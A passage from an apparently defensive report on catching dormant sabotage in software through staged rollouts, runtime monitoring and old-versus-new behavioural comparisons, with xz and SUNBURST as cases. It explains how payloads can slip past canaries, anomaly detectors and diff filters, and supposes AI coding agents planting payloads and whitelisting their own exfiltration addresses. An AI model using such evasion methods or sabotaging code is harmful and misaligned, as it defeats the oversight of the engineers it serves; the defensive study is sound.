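A staged rollout limits harm only if the payload activates before the rollout ends. In a hypothetical rollout, the new version serves 1% of traffic on day one, 10% on day two, 50% on days three and four, and all traffic from day five. Once active, the payload makes 20% of requests fail.

| When the payload activates | Exposure at that moment | Failed requests across the whole service |
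|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Day 2 | 10% | 2% |
| Day 3 or 4 | 50% | 10% |
| Day 5 or any later date | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the rollout neither detects the payload nor reduces the number of machines affected, so the company is no better off than if it had released the new version to everyone on the first day. The engineers may also have become more confident in the code because it passed every check.

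Google suffered an accidental version of this on 12 June 2025. According to its incident report, which the ticketing company Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers had added a feature to Service Control on 29 May. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is allowed. The new code went out region by region without trouble because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout.

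Two weeks later, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) describes the rollout as "staging land mines across regions". Like a logic bomb, the fault had a trigger and a harmful effect, though nobody had intended either. Google runs one of the most developed canary systems in the industry, so the failure is good evidence that careful staging does not help when the trigger never occurs during the rollout.

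A trigger that counts from installation is easier to catch than one set for a fixed date. Suppose the payload waits 14 days after each machine receives it, much as the SUNBURST backdoor waited before it contacted its operators. In the schedule above, the machines handling the first 1% of traffic would then be affected four days before the last machines. A company that was still comparing its machines could notice the early failures and remove the code from the rest. A fixed date would produce no early failures, because every machine with a correct clock reaches it at the same time.

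### Watching for longer

The most direct remedy is to observe a new version for longer, so Li and colleagues built Azure's monitor with two time windows. A fast part examines the hour before and after each deployment, and a slower part looks for problems over 30 days. In one case the system found a fault more than 32 hours after the release. Such faults usually need a specific user activity to trigger them, such as accessing a certain folder.

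The longer window helps catch sabotage triggered after a short delay or by a rare input, but it makes it harder to tell which release caused a failure. Azure makes more than 300 deployments a day. When something fails, the monitor checks earlier changes to the affected machines and gives the most recent ones the most weight. It also gives a release less weight as it ages. This is sensible for accidental bugs, but it makes a delayed payload harder to trace to the release that introduced it.

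Li and colleagues describe an update that accidentally deleted an important folder but caused no immediate failure. A customer's operating-system update later failed when it tried to use the folder, and the monitor wrongly attributed the failure to that second update. Engineers investigating a payload that activated months after release could make the same mistake repeatedly, with hundreds of newer releases to suspect.

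Better statistics can help with failures that arrive late. A standard significance test assumes engineers look at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. If they look every hour and stop at the first alarming result, they will raise too many false alarms. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that stays valid however often someone checks. It is meant for online experiments where outcomes such as purchases take time to appear, and the same reasoning applies to delayed crashes.

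The method counts an outcome that has not yet occurred as zero and estimates the difference between the two versions so far. Lindon and Kallus deliberately avoid predicting unobserved outcomes. If a payload is set to trigger on a date in 2028, the correct estimate of the harm so far is zero until that date.

Running a canary for longer also delays other releases. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. A team that releases every day therefore cannot run each canary for a week. It could bundle a week's changes into one release, but that would make it harder to find the change that caused a failure. AI coding agents make this problem worse if they produce more changes to release.

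Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that routes internet traffic to customers' applications, gives an idea of how much delay a company will accept. On 29 October 2025 a faulty configuration passed every health check in a staged rollout and spread worldwide before a delayed clean-up task ran and triggered a crash. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, report that Microsoft then made the clean-up run immediately, so that such a fault would appear within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and longer waits, so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach all sites instead of five to ten.

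According to a second *Azure Front Door* post (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes by March 2026 and was aiming for 15. By then each server had a separate process that tried out new configurations before the live system loaded them. Customers expect such changes to take effect within minutes, so even an hour's wait was apparently too long to keep. New versions of the service's own code take two to three weeks to roll out, and Microsoft acknowledges that hidden bugs can go undetected even then.

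### Different stages for different customers

A company can also choose who receives a new version first. It might start with its own staff, continue with customers who can tolerate a failure, and leave hospitals or banks until last, so that they benefit from whatever the earlier groups discover. After its 2025 outage, Google planned to do something similar by putting every change to critical programs behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers install new code without turning it on. They can then enable the code for one project at a time, starting with Google's own.

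Google says this would have caught the Service Control fault before it reached customers. It would do less against a saboteur. Turning on a feature gradually runs the feature's code, but a date check inside that code returns the same harmless answer for every project until the date arrives. A saboteur could also put the payload in code that the flag doesn't control.

Staging by customer works poorly against a trigger that depends on the customer. If the payload activates only when it finds a particular bank's name in a database, *q* is zero for everyone else, and the stages before the bank receives the code reveal nothing. To catch such triggers early, the company would need to put some of every kind of customer in the canary, including those it most wants to protect.

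Small groups also produce little data. Meta lets its engineers skip some checks on the smallest canaries because the results would be mostly noise. If only certain customers can set off a payload, only their requests count towards *n*, and a canary with plenty of traffic overall may include very few of them.

### Keeping an old version in service

A more radical option is to leave part of production on an older version indefinitely. If the rest fails on a trigger date, the held-back part keeps working, provided its version predates the sabotage. Only this remedy of the three can limit the harm from a trigger date several years away. It does not detect the payload in advance, but if the old version still works while the new one fails, engineers can look for the cause in what changed between the two.

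Microsoft has built a limited version of this. After the October 2025 outage, it moved some critical Azure services to a separate fleet of servers that runs on a day-old configuration. In February 2026, engineers simulated the complete loss of Azure Front Door, and the critical services switched over without affecting traffic. The drill is evidence that a reserve system can take over, but it tested an outage, not hidden code.

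The delay has to be longer than the dormant period. Running a fleet one day behind protects it from a fault that appears within a day of release, but would not have helped with the Service Control fault, which took two weeks to appear. If a payload waits two years, a fleet that runs one year behind will already contain it when it activates. Only a version that engineers never replace avoids this problem, and even that version may contain something an earlier saboteur planted before the company set it aside.

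The held-back part also needs enough capacity. If it normally handles 10% of the traffic and the machines handling the other 90% crash, it cannot serve everybody, so the company has to decide in advance which functions to keep running. The held-back part needs its own data too, because if both versions write to the same database, a payload in the new one can corrupt the records that the old one depends on.

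A permanent holdback takes more work to maintain as time passes. Engineers have to maintain two versions and keep them compatible, which limits how they can change data formats and connections to other services. CloudKitchens had outages when old and new versions used different formats during a single rollout, and a permanent holdback would make that a constant risk. Most companies could probably justify one only for a few essential functions that rarely need to change.

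### Security fixes cannot always wait

Delaying an update also delays any repairs it contains. Microsoft's *azure front door* blog page describes Java4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used Java software platform that became public on 17 November 2026. Under certain conditions, the flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and the main way to remove it completely is to update Java. If a company kept a tenth of its servers on an old version of Java to guard against possible sabotage, those servers would remain open to a known attack.

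This is a strong objection to a long delay for every change, but a weaker one to a delay with exceptions. A company can apply a security fix to the old version without the months of other changes made since. The fix is usually much smaller than a full release, so reviewers can read it closely. In early 2018 Microsoft quickly sent a fix for Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, to millions of machines while new features continued on their normal schedule.

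A saboteur can exploit this exception by labeling a harmful change as an urgent fix. Urgent changes made in good faith can also fail, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which began with an update to security software. Urgent changes therefore still need some staging. Azure Front Door takes a reasonable middle course with the daily updates to its lists of attack signatures and suspicious addresses. They go through several stages with more than 12 hours of observation, which is enough to reveal most accidental faults while keeping the lists useful.

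When a change fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a company should usually accept the shorter observation period, because the danger is known and immediate. For ordinary changes, waiting a few extra days reduces security only slightly and will expose payloads with short delays or fairly common triggers. Waiting months instead of days is much harder to justify, because it delays many more repairs and a saboteur can defeat it by changing one date in the code.

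## What can runtime monitoring notice when the code wakes?

Runtime monitoring means watching software for unusual behaviour while it runs. A staged rollout ends after days or weeks, but monitoring can continue for as long as the software is in use, so a saboteur cannot avoid it just by choosing a later trigger date. Monitoring can reveal a payload that crashes programs, starts unfamiliar processes or contacts a new address. It is much less likely to reveal one that does something the program routinely does, such as reading customer records. It can also reveal a payload only after the payload starts to act, which is too late if the payload erases a database in a few seconds.

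### What monitoring records

The application reports errors and response times, the same measurements that a canary analysis compares. The operating system can record system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or use the network. Network equipment records outgoing connections, and DNS servers, which translate names such as example.com into numerical addresses, record which names each machine looks up. Databases can log which account read which records.

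System calls are especially useful to monitor because a program can do little harm without them. A payload can run calculations in memory on its own, but it needs the operating system to read a file, send data out or kill a process. *GoLeash* (2025) describes a tool that enforces separate system-call rules for each package in a Go program. A date-formatting package that opened a network connection would break its rules, even in a program that uses the network constantly.

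*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways a monitoring system can decide what deserves an alert, signature detection and anomaly detection. In signature detection, people write rules in advance that describe undesirable behaviour, so the system tends to miss attacks that nobody has thought of. In anomaly detection, the system learns what is normal for a user or machine and treats anything unusual as suspect. This can catch new kinds of attack, but an attacker may be able to teach the system that harmful activity is normal.

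Sabotage written for one company's product has no known signature, so a useful rule has to describe what the program is allowed to do. A rule such as "This server may contact only these six addresses" works even against code nobody has seen before. An unexpected network route can be a strong signal. For example, an alert about Tor traffic led AISI's staff to the agents' attacks in July 2026.

### Which payloads leave a trace

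| Payload | What monitoring could show | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the application | Crashes and restarts | Very little, though the cause may stay unclear |
| Downloads and runs another program | A process this service has never started before | A service that starts many different programs anyway |
| Sends data to the attacker's server | A new network destination | Sending the data through an address the service already uses |
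| Lets in anyone who types a secret string | Odd activity after the login | An intruder who behaves like an ordinary user |
| Copies out a few records a day | Slightly more data read and sent | Normal variation from day to day |
| Writes plausible wrong values | Nothing unusual | The program writes similar values all day |

Small leaks are hard to see because ordinary traffic varies so much. Suppose a service reads a million customer records a day, and the total rises or falls by 3%, or 30,000 records, from one day to the next. A payload that copies 500 records a day adds 0.05%, which nobody could pick out of the daily total, but in 200 days it would have copied 100,000 records. A new destination for the data would be far easier to spot than the extra volume.

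Wrong data is even harder to detect. If a payload changes the price on one invoice in a thousand, the program makes the same system calls, contacts the same database and takes the same time as before. Engineers can catch it only by checking whether the values make sense, for example by comparing invoices with the price list. An application could have detected Sharp7Extend's silent write failures by reading each value back from the controller.

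### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins. An attacker had hidden it in liblzma, the library behind the xz compression tool, which is part of many Linux systems. It targeted sshd, the server program that decides who may log in to a machine remotely. sshd doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. The backdoor could therefore run inside sshd.

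In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, describes how he discovered the backdoor. Over several weeks, he had noticed odd symptoms on machines running a development version of Debian. Logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. He timed a login attempt with a nonexistent user name at 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it.

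The extra half second came from setup. Each time sshd started, the backdoor searched the tables that list the functions in memory until it found the one that checks login keys, then substituted its own code. The payload could then wait silently for an attacker to send the right input, but the code that installed it had to run at every start. Much dormant sabotage would not cause such a delay. A date trigger, for example, needs hardly any setup, because a computer can compare two dates in far less than a millionth of a second.

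The attacker had tried to make the backdoor difficult to study. It ran only if the program had the usual path for sshd and certain settings were absent, including some that programmers use for debugging. It also appeared to detect some debuggers. When Freund started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared until he recreated the conditions of a normal start. On his older machine, even printing sshd's help text then took about 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds when one of those settings was present. In the next release, version 5.6.1, the attacker also tried to remove the Valgrind errors.

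When Freund posted his findings on 29 March 2024, most of the distributions that had adopted the two bad versions had put them only in pre-release editions. His discovery is good evidence that runtime behaviour can expose code that people missed in the source. It is weaker evidence for automated monitoring, because no alert fired. Freund noticed a delay that many others would have blamed on the network, and he had the skill and patience to trace it. A company that compared login times before and after the update could have seen the same jump, but might well have treated it as a performance problem.

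A fixed rule could have caught the backdoor earlier, while the library was being built. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that limits which files each phase of a build may open. The researchers set a rule that the compile phase should not open the project's test files. When they built the compromised version, Foreman warned about two files, both of which contained the attacker's hidden code. The researchers knew where the code was when they wrote the rule, but the rule makes sense for most projects and does not depend on how the backdoor works. The rule would not catch malicious code in ordinary source files, which the compiler is supposed to open.

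### SUNBURST

SUNBURST made much less noise. Attackers planted it in Orion, a product from the company SolarWinds that organisations use to monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) and a follow-up, Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2020), explain how it woke up:

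1. The code checked that it was running inside the right Orion process.
2. It looked at when its own file had last changed, and did nothing until 12 to 14 days had passed. It picked the exact delay at random.
3. It stopped if the machine did not belong to a company network, or if the network's name was on a list that probably came from SolarWinds' own test systems.
4. It searched for security and analysis tools. If it found certain ones it paused and tried again later, and it tried to disable others.
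5. It looked up a name ending in avsvmcloud.com, which contained an encoded form of the victim's network name. The answer told it to keep waiting, shut down for good or contact another server for commands.
6. If it went on to contact that server, it disguised the traffic as messages from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate part of the product.

The backdoor waited a random time, up to nine hours, between lookups, so the lookups did not form a regular pattern. Because of the third step, SolarWinds could have watched the software on its own test networks for months without seeing the backdoor contact anyone.

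FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found SUNBURST through something the intruders did later. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) reports that in late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for two-factor login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff followed up and learned that the employee had not registered it, so somebody else was using the account.

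More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead about how the intruders got in, they examined a SolarWinds server and decided to decompile the Orion software, turning the finished program back into something a person can read. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code. Mandia said there was "no magical wand" for finding backdoors in trusted software, and that only thousands of hours of earlier forensic work had led them to decompile Orion.

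The intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months by then. In Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, Mandia says they were active for about three hours one day, and then a week might go by before they returned.

The code had been in circulation even longer. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first Orion releases containing it to 20 February 2020. FireEye examined a copy that SolarWinds had digitally signed on 24 March. The attackers removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems in June, but customers kept running the versions they had installed. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, 296 days after the first release and 263 days after the signing. Eckels and colleagues put the period without detection at seven months, but they wrote before SolarWinds published its timeline.

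Other organisations had evidence of the intrusion before FireEye did. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that one of the company's Orion servers looked up an avsvmcloud.com name on 29 September 2020. On 5 October the server downloaded a new payload, and the company's behavioural monitoring blocked it immediately. Staff isolated the server, investigated and notified SolarWinds. They concluded that the attack had failed and thought it was an isolated incident.

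SolarWinds also investigated two customer incidents that it later thought might be connected to SUNBURST. In one, the customer and two outside security companies helped investigate, and still nobody found the backdoor. Monitoring at Palo Alto Networks blocked the payload, but it is much harder to work out that a trusted product fetched it. A company that closes such an alert once it has cleaned the machine may leave the planted code running elsewhere.

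DNS logs also held traces for months. Unit 42 later searched its records and found requests for avsvmcloud.com from April to November, peaking in July, but nobody knew to search for that name until December. A rule that let Orion servers look up only a short list of approved names could have flagged the first request, however well the attackers disguised the later traffic. Such a rule is practical for a server that connects to a few fixed systems, but much less so for a web browser or a service that connects to thousands of customers' systems.

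The attackers were harder to notice because they left most victims alone. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the hack compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies and potentially exposed 18,000 other organisations. If those figures are right, the intruders went further at only about 0.6% of the exposed organisations. The rest had no stolen account or second phone to notice, only a program that occasionally looked up an odd domain name.

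### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time, the time between a compromise and its detection, is the usual measure of how quickly defenders notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In 52% of investigations the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024.

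These figures describe intrusions, in which an attacker has to log in, move between machines and copy data, and each action can set off an alert. Dormant code does none of these things. The median also covers many criminal attacks meant to have an immediate effect, such as ransomware, which becomes obvious when the attacker demands payment. And Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that somebody has discovered, so its data doesn't include code that is still dormant.

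The dwell time of planted code also depends on whether it is measured from installation or activation. Suppose a company installed one of the malicious NuGet packages in August 2024, the payload activated on its trigger date in August 2027, and engineers noticed the crashes within a minute. The dwell time is one minute if measured from activation but three years if measured from installation. Good monitoring can shorten the time between activation and detection, but it has no effect on the years before activation.

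The espionage figure is probably more relevant, because spies also try to stay hidden. Even 122 days is less than half the time SUNBURST was in circulation. Long waits also make an attack harder to investigate once it is detected. Kutscher reports that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM had gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90. A company that discovers a payload after two years may no longer have any record of what the program did when it was first installed.

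### Why most alerts are false

Sabotage is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson calls the mistake of overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, and illustrates it with a medical test for a rare disease. The same numbers work for software. Suppose one release in 10,000 contains sabotage, a detector flags 99% of sabotaged releases, and it also flags 1% of harmless ones. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged release really contains sabotage:

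P(sabotage | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Suppose that 100 of a million releases contain sabotage, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless releases. An engineer who investigates all 10,098 alerts will find that about 99 in every 100 are false.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught every sabotaged release, the share of real alerts would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

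| False-alarm rate | False alerts per million releases | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how common sabotage is. If sabotage is rarer, the results are worse. The 99% detection rate is also generous, because it applies only after the payload activates. Until then, a sabotaged release sets off alerts no more often than a harmless one, so an alert is not evidence of sabotage.

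Axelsson also gives the example of a small site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day, where two intrusions each affect ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it can falsely flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching increase in attacks.

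More recent evidence supports this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites measurements from one large security centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. The figure comes from a single site, but it is a hundred times worse than the result of the calculation above.

False alarms also accumulate, because a monitor checks the program again every day, or every second, for as long as it runs. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, a harmless program has a 97% chance of setting it off at least once in a year. Keeping the yearly chance down to 1% would require a daily rate of about one in 36,000.

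A quick second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose engineers put the 10,098 flagged releases through another test that also catches 99% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless releases. About 98 sabotaged releases and 100 harmless ones would remain, so half of the alerts would be real. FireEye's staff did something similar when they checked whether the employee had registered a new phone. The calculation holds only if the two tests make independent mistakes, and two detectors that learn from the same logs will often be wrong about the same events.

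### How accurate are anomaly detectors?

Recent tests suggest that anomaly detectors are far from achieving the required false-alarm rates. The best-studied ones record system activity as a graph, with lines connecting each process to the files it opened, the processes it started and the network addresses it contacted. They learn what normal graphs look like and flag the parts that differ. Researchers call them provenance-based detectors, where "provenance" means the history of events on a machine, not who wrote the code.

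In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. One test used an attack that had hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. Another used a long-running information theft in which the attacker was inside the machine before any detector was installed. The table shows averages over ten runs. NodLink's figures count only processes, while the others also count files and network connections.

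| Detector | Mining: malicious items found | Mining: false-alarm rate | Theft: malicious items found | Theft: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 51% | 19% | 35% |
| Flash | 0.4% | 4% | 25% | 30% |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.08% |
| Kairos | 2% | 52% | 13% | 26% |
| NodLink | 86% | 19% | 95% | 13% |

Magic, Flash and Kairos flagged harmless items more often than malicious ones in both tests. Orthrus raised few false alarms but found almost nothing. NodLink did much better, largely because the mining attack used encoded commands that looked very different from normal ones. In the theft test it found 11.4 of the 12 malicious processes on average, but raised 1,543 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms were real, even though about one in 1,000 processes was malicious, ten times the rate assumed in the calculation above.

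The theft more closely resembles a data leak by planted code. Xiao and colleagues note that its activity looked like normal network use, since programs often load libraries and connect to the internet. NodLink found the theft even though its training data included the attacker's activity, because that activity was rare compared with everything else. A payload that had leaked data steadily since the software's first day might be harder to find, because the detector would have learned the leak as normal behaviour.

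Detectors are more likely to raise false alarms when the software they monitor changes. Xiao and colleagues also tested five detectors on a machine that ran unfamiliar processes every day and was not under attack. Three had false-alarm rates above 23%. About half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash concerned activity that was rare but already present in the training data. Grouping similar alarms cut NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to 10% and the manual work by two thirds, but this still leaves far too many alarms. A company whose AI coding agents change its software many times a day could have the same problem, because each release can introduce legitimate behaviour that the detector has never seen.

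A detector may not need machine learning to match some of these systems. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a simple allowlist, which flags any process whose name or file path did not appear in the training data. On all four main datasets, the allowlist scored best on two measures that balance missed attacks against false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was between 0.03% and 0.24%. Even so, the share of its alarms that were real ranged from 0.3% to 43% across the datasets.

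In the dataset where the allowlist reached 43%, about 88% of the alarms from Velox, a learned detector, were real, but it found less than 1% of the malicious processes. Those few detections can be enough to start an investigation if they include one from each attack, but they give investigators little help in working out what else the attacker did.

The allowlist would be less effective against dormant sabotage. A payload inside an approved program runs under that program's name and path, so the allowlist would not flag it. It would flag a second program that the payload downloaded and started, as the code in the AISI incident was meant to do, but it would miss a payload that corrupted records or leaked them from within the approved program.

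Published scores can also make detectors look better than they are. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines ThreaTrace, a detector with a reported precision of 93.8%. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are real, but only seven of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms, or 0.7%, fell on items that its own list marked as part of the attack. The high figure came from a scoring rule that gives credit for malicious items near an alarm and ignores false alarms near a malicious item. An alarm close to an attack may still help an investigator, but a company can't use the score to work out how many alarms it would have to check for each real one.

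Moon and colleagues also explain why false alarms can increase after a detector is deployed. Many detectors set their threshold at the highest score recorded during a period of normal activity. If later activity is similar, each new harmless item has a 1 in (*N* + 1) chance of exceeding that threshold, where *N* is the number of items in the normal period. With 10,000 items in that period and a million harmless items afterwards, the company should expect about 100 false alarms. In one experiment, using only a sample of a day's normal data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464. A longer record of normal behaviour helps, but frequent software releases make old records less relevant.

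These tests concern outside attackers on whole machines, and none measures how often a detector would catch a payload inside a company's own software. A single application's behavior is easier to describe than a whole machine's, so narrow rules for it could work better than a learned baseline. A payment service, for example, might need to contact only a bank and two databases, and never to start another program. Departures from those rules would be rare enough for someone to investigate each one. The company would have to keep the rules where its coding agents could not change them. Otherwise, an agent could plant a payload and add the address it contacts to the approved list in the same release.

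## Can comparing the new version with the old reveal hidden behaviour?

Running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing their answers, which engineers call a behavioural diff, can reveal hidden behaviour if it occurs during the comparison. Engineers can compare individual answers this way, whereas a canary and its baseline serve different users and can be compared only on totals such as error rates. If the old version quotes £40 for an order and the new one quotes £400, the difference is visible even though both requests succeeded and took the same time. Runtime monitoring would probably miss a plausible wrong value like this.

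### Copying live requests

Engineers often make the comparison with shadow traffic, a copy of the requests that real users send:

1. A user's request arrives at a proxy, a program that sits in front of the service and passes requests on.
2. The proxy sends the request to the old version and a copy to the new one.
3. The old version's answer goes back to the user.
4. A comparison program records any difference between the two answers, together with the request that caused it, and then discards the new version's answer.

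Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* points out that the test doesn't affect users and shows how the new version handles a full production load. Some cloud platforms now copy the traffic themselves. Snowflake's *Shadow traffic for gateways (Preview)* (2026) describes a gateway that sends every request to the main service and copies a chosen percentage to one or more shadow services.

The shadow copy of the new version receives real customers' data. Even though its answers are discarded, a payload in it could send that data to an attacker as easily as it could from production, so engineers need to restrict the shadow copy's network access.

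### Filtering out random variation

Two copies of the same program often answer the same request differently, because the answer contains the time, a random number or data that has just changed. Twitter's tool *Diffy* (2015) deals with this by sending each request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old one. Any disagreement between the two old copies must be random variation, so Diffy ignores differences between the new version and the first old copy if the two old copies disagree about as often.

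Diffy uses rates of disagreement because the result of a single request can be misleading. If the answer contains a random yes or no, then on a quarter of requests the two old copies will agree by chance and the new version will differ from both.

A saboteur could get past this filter by changing a part of the answer that varies anyway. For example, a login service gives each user a long random token that proves who they are. If a new version issued tokens that an attacker could predict, Diffy would ignore the difference from the old copies' tokens, because properly random tokens would differ every time too.

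GitHub needed a similar comparison when it rewrote the code that controls access to repositories. GitHub's *Scientist* describes the resulting Ruby library, which runs old and new code inside one program. At each call, the library runs both versions in random order, records their results and running times, and returns the old version's result. If the new code raises an error, the library records it and the user notices nothing.

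Scientist lets engineers test a single function without running a second copy of the whole service. However, the new code has the same access as the rest of the program, and a payload that killed the process would take down the live service. Running both versions also takes about twice as long if they are equally fast, according to InfoQ (2016). GitHub recommends running an experiment only until engineers are confident in the new code, so a saboteur could write code that stays dormant until the experiment ends.

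### Current practice

GitHub used the same approach in 2025 when it rebuilt the search feature for issues (bug reports and other tasks). It ran 1% of nearly 160 million daily searches through both the old and new systems. At first, engineers compared only the number of results each system returned. This is a sensible way to find broken searches, but it would miss a payload that replaced one result with another.

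Companies also use such comparisons to check AI-written code. Wakim's *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring* describes a project at the monitoring company Datadog between December 2025 and February 2026. Engineers designed a new database structure, and AI tools did much of the work of translating the old code to fit it. The old and new systems then ran side by side for weeks while a separate program compared their answers every 30 seconds. The switch to the new system caused no incidents.

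*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how another Datadog team had an AI agent write a replacement for Redis, a widely used program that keeps data in memory. The team ran the replacement in a shadow cluster with the same workload as the original. Their main evidence that the program was correct came from automated checks instead of code review, because agents produced code faster than people could read it. This may work well for accidental bugs, but it is risky against dormant sabotage, because reading the code may be the only way to find a payload before it activates.

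The monitoring company Checkly compared its AI-written service with recorded outputs instead of live copies. *We Let AI Agents Rewrite a 92M-Message-a-Day Service in Go* explains that engineers ran the old service on realistic inputs, saved its outputs, and required the new version to match them byte for byte, with placeholders for values that always vary, such as timestamps. The new version passed, but retries began to fail almost as soon as Checkly moved its own internal accounts to it. The agent had written its code for the test system's three retry queues, while production had up to 18 in each region. This mistake was accidental, but a saboteur could use the same kind of difference between test and production as a trigger.

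### One wrong price in 50,000

Suppose an online shop's pricing service handles 10 million requests a day, and a new version returns the wrong price for one request in 50,000. The chance of seeing at least one difference in *n* copied requests is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the shop needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/50,000) ≈ 149,800

or about 150,000 requests. The time this takes depends on the share of requests that the shop copies:

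| Share of requests copied | Copied requests per day | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | 22 minutes |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 14,800 | 676 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 4 years |

GitHub's 1% would be enough for this shop. The last two rows use sampling rates from Meta. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform there that records requests to a recommendation service and replays them to old and new versions. Those rates suit a huge service whose engineers are looking mainly for slowdowns and crashes, but they would be far too low for this shop. If the wrong price depends on what is in the request, the shop would need to sample new requests, because replaying the same ones would not improve the chance of including one that triggers it.

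On average, the new version returns three wrong prices for every 150,000 copied requests. A canary that served as many requests would also return about three, but its error rate would not change because those requests would still count as successful. The behavioural diff also records the request behind each wrong price, so an engineer can repeat it and trace which part of the code produced the price.

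The three wrong prices are easy to notice only if little else has changed. If the same release introduces a rounding rule that correctly alters 2% of prices, the comparison will report about 3,003 differences. An engineer who reads 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of seeing a wrong price, and would need to read about 1,900 for a 95% chance. Random variation causes a similar problem. If exchange rates make the two old copies return different results for 0.1% of requests, there will be about 150 differences, give or take a dozen or so by chance, so Diffy would treat three more as noise.

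Engineers can filter out the intended differences by predicting them. In this example, a program could apply the new rounding rule to each old price and discard the difference if the result exactly matches the new price, leaving only the three wrong prices. Scientist also lets programmers list known differences to ignore, but a broad exception such as "ignore all discounted orders" would hide any payload that affects those orders. A company should not let an AI coding agent write such exceptions for its own changes.

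A team can also release rewrites separately from changes in behaviour. If a release is only supposed to reorganise the code, any non-random difference in behaviour needs an explanation. Fernandez-Ivern, in *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix*, says that filtering reduced the noise in such comparisons to effectively zero and made his team's most critical service much easier to rewrite. Behavioural diffs are probably most useful against sabotage in these releases, because there are no intended changes in behaviour to hide it.

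### Comparing side effects between releases

A payload that steals data may leave every output unchanged, so engineers can also compare how each version interacts with the network and the machine it runs on. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python packages before a company runs them. An AI model writes short programs that call the package functions the company's own application uses. The tool runs these programs with the old and new releases in an isolated environment and records the hosts they contact, the files they write, the processes they start and the sensitive settings they read. It flags anything that only the new release does.

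The researchers tried the tool on four real attacks. It found a new host and a new process in a compromised release of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, and a new host in a compromised release of ctx, a small utility package. It found nothing suspicious in either when the test programs loaded the package without calling any functions.

The tool flagged the compromised release of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, for an application that used the library's proxy server, where the harmful code was. It passed the same release for an application that used only the client functions. That second verdict may be right today, but it would no longer hold if the application later started using the proxy.

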